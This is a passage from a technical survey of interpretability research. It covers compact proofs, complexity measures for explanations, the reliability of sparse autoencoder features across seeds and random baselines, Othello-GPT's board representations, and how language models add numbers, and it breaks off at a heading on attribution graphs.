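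That paper applies the same perspective to crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but have features that span several layers. It argues that crosscoders suit compact proofs better than ordinary sparse autoencoders, which describe one layer at a time. It also says the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have written all the earlier proofs by hand.

Better tools for writing proofs would not stop errors from accumulating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise. Jaburi, Gross and others have proposed fine-tuning a network to match its explanation. This might reduce the noise, but the proof would then apply to the modified network. The Alignment Research Center doubts that guarantees for large networks will ever be practical, so it turned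 to heuristic explanations.

### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* asks more generally which of two competing explanations a researcher should prefer, and looks for the answer in the philosophy of science. An explanation must first be valid. It has to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could fail. After that, its quality depends on a list of virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three of them the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that played no part in forming the explanation), and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

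log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy means the probability that E gives to the observed data.

The number-finding network gives a simple test of the framework. One candidate explanation is the full trace of its computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge a trace to be accurate, precise and falsifiable, but highly complex and unable to predict anything new. They also consider it easy to vary, because a small change to one weight usually doesn't affect performance.

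The other candidate, "attend to larger numbers and copy them", does much better. It is fruitful, since the researchers found it by studying one network and then confirmed it in all 151. Its main claim is also hard to vary, because changing "larger" to "smaller" makes it predict the wrong answer almost every time. But changing the factor of 3.4 to 3.5 would not alter the predicted answers, so the factor is worth including only if the explanation also has to account for the attention scores.

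Simplicity is harder to judge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of entities an explanation assumes, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can give different results. For example, the full table of attention scores and the single factor 3.4 each count as one entity, though the table contains 4,096 numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the right measure for interpretability is still an open question.

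Even so, they favour compact proofs, because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity and generally needs a causal explanation to give a useful bound. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself, so this verdict is not entirely independent. Proof length differs from all three of their measures because it counts the work of checking a claim rather than the length of stating it. The network has 8,320 weights, which take 266,240 bits to write down at 32 bits each. Listing them and adding "this network usually returns the largest number" is a fairly short description, but checking it by brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations. Proof length is a sensible measure for someone who wants a guarantee, but a person may understand a mechanism without having a quick way to verify it.

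### The least complex explanation above a threshold

Gauderis and colleagues, who ask for the least complex explanation that is faithful enough, do measure simplicity by the length of the description. They divide it into two parts:

description length = representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Representation complexity is how much description it takes to specify the parts of the network and how they connect. Interpretation complexity is how much it takes to relate those parts to concepts a person already has.

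The worked example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs that identifies two animals and two colours. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each component or connection counts as 16. As a single block, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into smaller blocks reduces this to 1,824 bits, and removing an unnecessary link between the animal and colour calculations reduces it to 1,744. The final version also shows that the two calculations are separate.

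We can count bits the same way for the attention scores of the number-finding network. Written out as one block, the 64-by-64 table takes 4,096 × 8 + 3 × 16 = 32,816 bits. The single pattern that dominates it takes only 1,104 bits: 64 numbers for the last token, 64 for the token attended to, two components and three connections. The remainder is on average about 1/620, or 0.16 percent, as strong as the main pattern. If the user allows an error of 1 percent by this measure, the short version is the right choice. If the user allows only 0.1 percent, the explanation needs at least a second pattern, which brings the total to at least 2,128 bits.

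These figures cover only representation complexity. A shorter description can use parts that are harder for people to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues accept a simplification only if it saves at least as many bits of representation complexity as it adds in interpretation complexity. The attention pattern almost certainly meets this condition, because its values rise steadily with the size of the number, which anyone can recognise. But in general, nobody knows how to measure interpretation complexity in bits. The paper proves that every compression meets the condition if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that are easier to interpret, but designing such a code requires knowing in advance which parts people will find easy.

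The compact proofs reveal a problem with the account's error limit for each component. The limit assumes that someone who can reconstruct every component can reconstruct the behaviour of the whole. That is true if the reconstructions are exact, but small errors can combine. In the number-finding network, small errors in separate matrices were enough to make the guarantee worthless. The real errors may well cancel, but a limit on each component doesn't show that they do. Gauderis and colleagues already limit the error of the whole network when they restructure it, and it would make sense to limit the error of the assembled explanation too.

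## Sparse autoencoder features: whether a network has natural categories

In the earlier cases, researchers supplied the terms used in the explanations, such as "the repeated name" or "the carry", and the tests on Llama 3.1 8B showed how easily a supplied term can seem to fit. With sparse autoencoders, researchers first find recurring parts in a network's activations and then name them. If these parts were the network's own categories, researchers could use them to explain everything else the network does. Experiments since 2024 have made it look much less likely that the parts are the network's own categories, but the results point to different reasons.

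### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons make poor categories because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which lets a layer store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and only a few are present at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the feature at (−0.5, 0.87) is present, with strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). Each neuron also helps represent at least one of the other features.

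A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations. It is a small network with one very wide hidden layer. An encoder turns the activations x into a long list f, most of which is zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ replaces negative values with zero. Each entry in f is called a latent, and each latent has a direction in W_dec. These directions make up the dictionary. Training minimises

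loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Reconstruction alone can't determine the strengths in the two-neuron example. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0, 2 and 0 produce the same activations as 1, 3 and 1, or 5, 7 and 5. The penalty is lowest for 0, 2 and 0, which is the right answer in this example. Nobody knows the right answer for a real network, so researchers using this method have to assume that the right answer is sparse.

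The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. Newer designs avoid this by limiting how many latents can be active. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep only the k largest values for each token.

Researchers usually name latents automatically. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. The auto-interpretability score measures how well this description predicts where the latent is active in other passages.

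### Why the sparsest dictionary is not the shortest description

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability, because nobody can collect human ratings fast enough to train on them. Sparsity is a reasonable stand-in if people can understand each latent separately and add up the meanings, a property the paper calls independent additivity. Without it, a reader of a 25,000-item dictionary might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of latents.

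They propose using description length instead. If L₀ is the average number of active latents, D the size of the dictionary and B the number of bits needed for each strength, describing one token's activations takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

The logarithm is the cost of saying which latent is active. A bigger dictionary usually allows fewer active latents for the same reconstruction error, but each one costs more to identify. For GPT-2 small, with 7 bits per strength, the formula gives:

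| Description of one token's activations | Active items | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| An ordinary sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One item for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the 7 bits by log₂ D instead of adding them. The autoencoder's description is the shortest whichever figure is used, so the sparsest possible dictionary does not give the shortest description. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because its description reproduces only 93 percent of the variance, while the other two are exact.

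The formula also leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers take about 154 million bits. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so it becomes the shorter description after about 39,000 tokens. No amount of data would make the dictionary of all possible texts the shorter description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many sizes, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and looked for the one that gave the shortest description. Small dictionaries with many active latents contained dots and fragments. Very large, sparse ones contained nearly complete digits, much like the training images. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits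 could share.

Maximizing sparsity and minimizing description length also lead to different choices about when to split a category. Suppose blue things appear in 10 percent of inputs and squares appear in 10 percent, possibly with some overlap. An autoencoder can have one latent for each, or three latents that are never active together, for blue things that aren't squares, squares that aren't blue, and blue squares.

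| Inputs with a blue square | Latents | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no correlation) | Blue, square | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | Three exclusive latents | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strong correlation) | Blue, square | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | Three exclusive latents | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Three latents are always sparser, but with these figures they give a shorter description only when blue squares appear in more than about 2.5 percent of inputs, two and a half times as often as expected by chance.

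Minimising description length is a better rule for choosing features than maximising sparsity, but it only finds the shortest description of a set of activations. The network may not compute with the units used in that description.

### Reasons to expect natural categories

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the canonical set of units that many researchers hoped to find. The set would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit could be divided into smaller ones). With a complete list, researchers might be able to check that a model never lies by looking for every feature involved in lying.

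John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is one reason to hope that networks have natural categories. It starts from the observation that very little of the information in one part of the world matters far away. Someone across the room from a container of gas may need to know its temperature, but not where each molecule is. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are compact summaries like temperature, and a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that training data inherits regularities from the natural world, and that a network can generalise only to the extent that it has learned them.

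A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) objected that languages, cultures and even academic fields produce different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first might form the concept of blue. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the two systems observed different things. That seems fair, but they then have to specify how much shared experience the hypothesis requires, and a language model's experience is mostly text.

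Another reason is that separately trained networks often end up with similar representations. Huh and others proposed in 2024 that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, notes that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect different designs to converge. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) suggests that superposition can make networks look less alike than they are. But networks may also converge because they have similar designs and learn from similar human-made data, in which case another kind of learner might not share their categories.

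Steering provides a more direct argument that a network has natural categories. If increasing a latent labelled "refusal" makes a model refuse, that is good evidence that the latent's direction has an effect, but weaker evidence that it is one of the network's categories. Parasite features show that a direction can control an output without being part of the normal computation. Joshi and colleagues also cite cases in which researchers could read a concept accurately from a direction but could not reliably change behaviour with it.

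### Splitting, absorption and composition

Once a canonical dictionary is large enough, enlarging it further should add only items that are never used. In practice, categories keep dividing as dictionaries grow, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe an early case from Anthropic's research, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Some splits are informative, but the same research found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

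A related problem is absorption, which Chanin and others studied in 2024. A dictionary may contain a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The direction for "lion" can include the information that the word starts with L, so the general latent can stay inactive on "lion", which reduces the sparsity penalty. The general latent then means something like "starts with L, except for lion and some other words". The label "starts with L" would look right on most examples but give no way to predict the exceptions.

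Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty encourages this whenever one category contains another. An ordinary sparse autoencoder does best with one latent for birds and another for animals that aren't birds. A code that first records whether something is an animal, and only then whether an animal is a bird, always takes fewer bits. But it has more active latents, so the penalty never favors it.

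Leask and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders only refine what smaller ones contain. They used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error usually fell if a latent added something new, and usually rose if it duplicated something already present, because the combined autoencoder then counted the same information twice.

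Of the 1,536 latents in the larger autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". When this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. The smaller autoencoder was therefore missing information, as well as describing some things more coarsely.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller ones at once, as a latent for blue squares resembles both "blue" and "square". To decompose these latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a 49,152-item dictionary. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke the latent for "Albert Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with E, and the latent for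 "Android operating system" into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

The parts also closely resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 items, so the two levels are related. It is less clear whether "Einstein" is a compound. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and a network could represent Einstein as a single unit whose direction lies near those of other scientists. The result does show that a latent's presence in a large dictionary is no evidence that it is atomic. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

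### Different seeds, different features

Large and small dictionaries may differ only in their level of detail. To rule this out, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the size fixed. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the random starting weights.

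The latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 percent.

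This is still far more agreement than chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. Something in the activations leads different runs to learn many of the same latents, though the other latents depend on the run.

When Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders from nine random seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in an average autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Longer training increased agreement between the autoencoders, but larger dictionaries reduced it. If larger dictionaries were approaching a complete list of features, one would expect agreement to increase with dictionary size.

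Agreement depends partly on the autoencoders' design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and the older kind of autoencoder, which penalises feature strengths, and found more than 90 percent agreement. Paulo and Belrose also found the older kind more stable than TopK. They warn that an apparently encouraging result about agreement between layers may be an artefact, because it used Gemma Scope, a public collection in which every autoencoder started from the same seed.

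Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared in only one run were also easy to describe. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar latent in the other run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could not have told from the description that the latent depended on the seed.

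### Random networks and random dictionaries

A clear description might also reflect the text rather than the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others had all their weights randomized.

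They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and asked a language model to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage fit the latent's description. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the gap was larger in the smallest models. The test could still detect a lack of structure, since scores were close to chance when each occurrence of a token had a new random embedding.

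Random networks can give readable latents because text is already sparse. Most words and topics are absent from any passage. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties and D holds their directions, multiplying by random weights W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the list, so an autoencoder may still recover the list. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a non-linear step can make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

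A simple extra measurement, how varied the tokens that activate a latent are, did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, these tokens became more varied in later layers, as one would expect if the model were forming more abstract categories. In the random models, latents usually stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that autoencoders may well find learned features, but that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that they have.

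*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version had a fixed random decoder, another had a fixed random encoder, and a "soft-frozen" version could change its decoder directions only slightly from their random starting points. The paper compared these with fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

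| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with single latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row weakens the argument from steering, because latents whose directions or activation patterns are largely random can be edited just as successfully. But the soft-frozen version was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so training could still determine up to 36 percent of each direction's squared length. In the version with a fixed decoder, training could still determine when each latent was active. The experiment shows that the usual tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has found the right categories, but it doesn't show that training adds nothing.

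Newer papers reach similar conclusions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports redundant latents and latents with multiple hidden meanings.

### Three diagnoses

These results are compatible with at least three views about the network. It may have natural categories that sparse autoencoders miss. It may have natural categories that don't correspond to human concepts. Or it may have no privileged categories at all, only descriptions that are more or less useful. The views make different predictions:

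| View | Different seeds and methods | Trained compared with random networks | Prediction on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real categories, poor method | Agreement rises as methods improve | Better methods find latents that random networks lack | Labels become more reliable as methods improve |
| Real but non-human categories | Methods agree even on latents that nobody can describe | A clear difference, but perhaps not in interpretability scores | Human labels fail where a new concept would succeed |
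| No privileged categories | Agreement stays partial, even among good methods | Trained networks differ, but no single dictionary captures how | The best dictionary depends on the task |

No published experiment runs all three tests on the same latents, so the evidence comes from different models and methods.

#### Does the method miss real categories?

Sparse autoencoders can miss categories that exist. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. When all directions were equally common, three kinds explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, so the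 activations contained enough information to identify nearly all of them.

When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Rare directions contribute little to the reconstruction error, so learning them during training does little to reduce it. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones to keep general categories intact, was among the three that recovered few directions.

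Failures like these could make seeds disagree even if every category were real, because each run might recover a different part of the list. In that case, one might expect TopK, which did best on the artificial data, to be the most reproducible design on real networks, but Paulo and Belrose found it less reproducible than the older kind. This is only a hint that real activations are not sums of independent directions, because Korznikov's group did not include the older kind in the artificial test.

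Some activations clearly have a structure other than separate directions. Leask and colleagues mention work by Engels and others in which a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week forms a circle. The natural unit may be the whole circle, much like the circles in modular addition. An autoencoder has to split it into separate directions, and Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds may split such shapes in different places.

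Researchers have proposed several remedies. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that "bird" can be active only when "animal" is. Others train two autoencoders together and force them to agree, and Paulo and Belrose report that this can improve TopK autoencoders. Because the training forces the two to agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) addresses a more basic gap, the lack of a testable account of what an atomic feature would be. Another approach, covered in a later case, decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations.

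Joshi and colleagues describe a remedy with a mathematical guarantee. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts, and under stated assumptions they recover those concepts up to order and scale. However, the method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. The categories it recovers therefore depend on which changes the researcher can observe, as well as on the network. The guarantee is still useful for deciding what data to collect.

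#### Are the categories real but not human?

Joshi and colleagues warn that people may impose human concepts on structure they have no words for. Networks do sometimes contain such structure. The frequencies in the modular addition networks were easy to find and reproducible across many runs, but nobody would have listed them as categories for doing sums. People can also learn unfamiliar concepts. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which concepts from a chess-playing system helped grandmasters improve.

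The evidence from language models is less favourable to this view. Paulo and Belrose found that latents that recur across seeds are easier to describe than the rest. If the stable categories were mostly non-human, these latents should be no easier to describe, and perhaps harder. But the comparison covers only what an autoencoder can find and a language model can put into words, so non-human categories could still be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

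A better test would start with latents that recur across seeds and methods but have poor descriptions. Researchers could teach people or models a new term for such a latent from examples, then test whether they can use it to predict the latent's behaviour on unfamiliar text. If they can, the category is learnable even though no existing word fits it.

#### Are there only useful descriptions?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether researchers should expect one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these levels is the only real one. A part that counts as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the next. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if one assumes that a single level is correct. The paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports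 prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a given purpose.

This is a good answer to feature splitting, but it doesn't fully answer the results on random seeds. Two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same activations with different seeds, don't obviously describe those activations at different levels. Someone who thinks both dictionaries are equally good has to say what each is good for, or admit that part of each is arbitrary.

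Philosophers' work on natural kinds distinguishes whether a category is real from whether it is the only correct way to divide things. John Stuart Mill observed that white things may have nothing in common except being white, while the members of a kind such as phosphorus share any number of other properties. By this standard, a latent marks a natural kind if knowing that it is active helps predict things that were not used to define it, such as how the network will treat a new sentence or what will happen after an intervention. A latent that only summarises the passages on which it was active is more like the category of white things.

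John Dupré argued that several overlapping classifications can all meet such a standard. Botanists have grouped onions with lilies, while cooks group them with garlic and leeks, and both groupings reflect real similarities. A network could likewise have many real categories without a canonical list. This position fits the evidence better than the idea of a unique dictionary, but it still requires each category to support successful predictions.

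Williams and colleagues also separate a representation's vehicle, the internal activity that carries information, from its content, which is what the activity represents. Many researchers use "feature" for both. Two networks could represent the same content with different vehicles, so a mismatch between their directions doesn't by itself show that they have different categories. On Williams and colleagues' account, a representation also has the function of guiding behaviour. The latents in Heap's random networks carry information about the text, but those networks never learned to use it, so on this account the latents represent nothing.

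At present, latents in a dictionary that recur across seeds seem to be reasonable candidates for natural categories, provided they also depend on training and predict behaviour on new inputs. There is little reason to claim that latents found in only one run are more than useful. Even usefulness needs evidence, since Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than other methods on practical tasks. The next case describes one demanding use of such features, which is to build a replacement model from them and see whether it behaves like the original.

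## Othello and ordinary addition: one rule or many heuristics

Researchers can more easily judge whether they have found a network's own categories when the task has short, exact rules, as board games and addition do. A network that masters such a task might have learned those rules, or it might have collected many rules of thumb that together give the same answers. Researchers have found evidence for both kinds of explanation, in a network that predicts Othello moves and in language models that add.

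### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can use, and nothing in the training data indicated that the squares form a board or that discs change colour. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate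 was still only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7 percent wrong at the seventh layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but in a non-linear form.

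To check that the network uses this information, they edited its activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was only 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have memorised the right moves for boards that never occur.

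### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

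Working out a disc's colour from its ownership also requires knowing whose turn it is. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's. Combining ownership and turn is an XOR problem, which no weighted sum can solve. The non-linear probes could compute XOR, so they recovered the board in terms of colour, which the network did not use.

The new categories also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single direction at each layer, such as the one for "mine", instead of editing the activations in many small steps. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the older method. The new explanation is therefore shorter and no less accurate. Nanda and colleagues still doubt that there is always a fact about which features are natural. If a network that computes gravity stored the square of a distance, one person could call this a non-linear representation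 of distance, and another a linear representation of the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

Later studies found that other networks also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models of different designs learned the board layout and had similar board features. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on mixtures of Othello variants, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on the boards of one variant could steer the network's moves in another almost as well as a probe trained on that second variant.

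They also trained a network on a mix of ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled move names. The board directions for the two versions seemed unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions reached only 0.68 after the same procedure. This is good evidence that the network's board representation is more than a record of which tokens tend to occur together.

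### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from all the moves at once. It can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, the network would need a layer for each one.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that earlier researchers had found doing part of this job. If the last move was A4 and the next two squares in the line, B4 and C4, are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is usually right, because a player who has just moved to A4 has often trapped the discs next to it. But if the move trapped discs along a different line, and B4 and C4 hold the other player's discs while D4 is empty, none of the three squares should become "theirs", and other parts of the network have to correct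 the mistake.

To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from up to four tests of the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variance in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the well-described neurons with the trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed those neurons.

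They also tested the descriptions individually. For each square, they removed the neurons that supposedly detect one pattern that makes a move there legal, and checked whether the network still predicted the move. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions something else keeps the move's probability higher. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the trees miss some mechanisms, including circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow explicit rules.

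The network may also use more than one method for the task. Nanda and colleagues expected it to work out the board first and then the legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, it often worked out the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, which suggests that it was also using the board.

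*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board from even a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. A one-layer network can't perform a long chain of updates, so finding the board in a network gives very little evidence of how the network computed it.

### Does the board help with new tasks?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that a network that has learned a world model should rely on it when it learns something new. Their test gives every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on a small set of labelled games, look at its answers for other games, and repeat this with many random labellings. Two scores summarise the results:

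- R-IB measures how often the network gives the same answer to two games that have reached the same board.
- D-IB measures how often it gives different answers to two games that have reached different boards.

On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, since a network that always output 1 would have a perfect R-IB. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore not made the transformer more likely to use the board.

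Vafa and colleagues then looked for what the networks were using instead. Every kind of network they tested was more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same legal moves. When they trained networks to output the board itself, the incorrect boards often still had the right legal moves. This makes sense because the original training never rewarded a network for telling apart boards with the same legal moves.

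The low D-IB is weaker evidence than it looks. Random labels follow no pattern that a network could learn from a few examples, so even a network that stored all 64 squares perfectly might give similar answers to boards that differ in one square. The R-IB is harder to dismiss, because a network that relies only on the board should give the same answer to two games with the same board.

These results are consistent with the interventions by Li's and Nanda's groups, which showed that the trained network uses the board to choose moves. The activations also contain other information about the game so far, which further training can use. A researcher can rely on the board explanation to steer Othello-GPT's moves, but it may not predict what the network learns next.

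Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. Their transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it to predict gravitational force, the formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsensical and differed between samples of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that what a transformer computes depends on how many past positions it receives. Transformers given only two computed forces, as in Newton's theory, while those given a long history fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws and still have a compact model of the orbits.

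### Heuristics and helices

Vafa and colleagues cite similar findings about arithmetic in support of their view. Nikankin and others argued in 2024 that language models add with a bag of heuristics. They studied the MLP neurons that mattered most for arithmetic in several models and found that many responded to simple patterns, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of answers in the nineties and another the scores of answers that end in 5, so that only 95 is raised by both.

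Their best evidence came from ablation. Removing the neurons for a heuristic reduced accuracy more on sums the heuristic applied to than on other sums. They concluded that an unordered collection of such neurons explains most of the models' accuracy.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a more unified explanation in 2025. They found that three language models represent a number a approximately as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

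a, and then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The line represents the number's size. Each circle represents the number's remainder after division by the circle's period, T, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

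Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with points on the fitted helix and found that the models could still add. This is stronger evidence for the helical representation than for the proposed algorithm, because they did not work out how the MLPs combine the two angles.

The two explanations may describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that responds when the answer leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5 implements a heuristic by Nikankin's definition, and also marks a position on the circle with period 5. The explanations differ on whether the neurons form an organised set that a few circles can describe.

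### Attribution graphs

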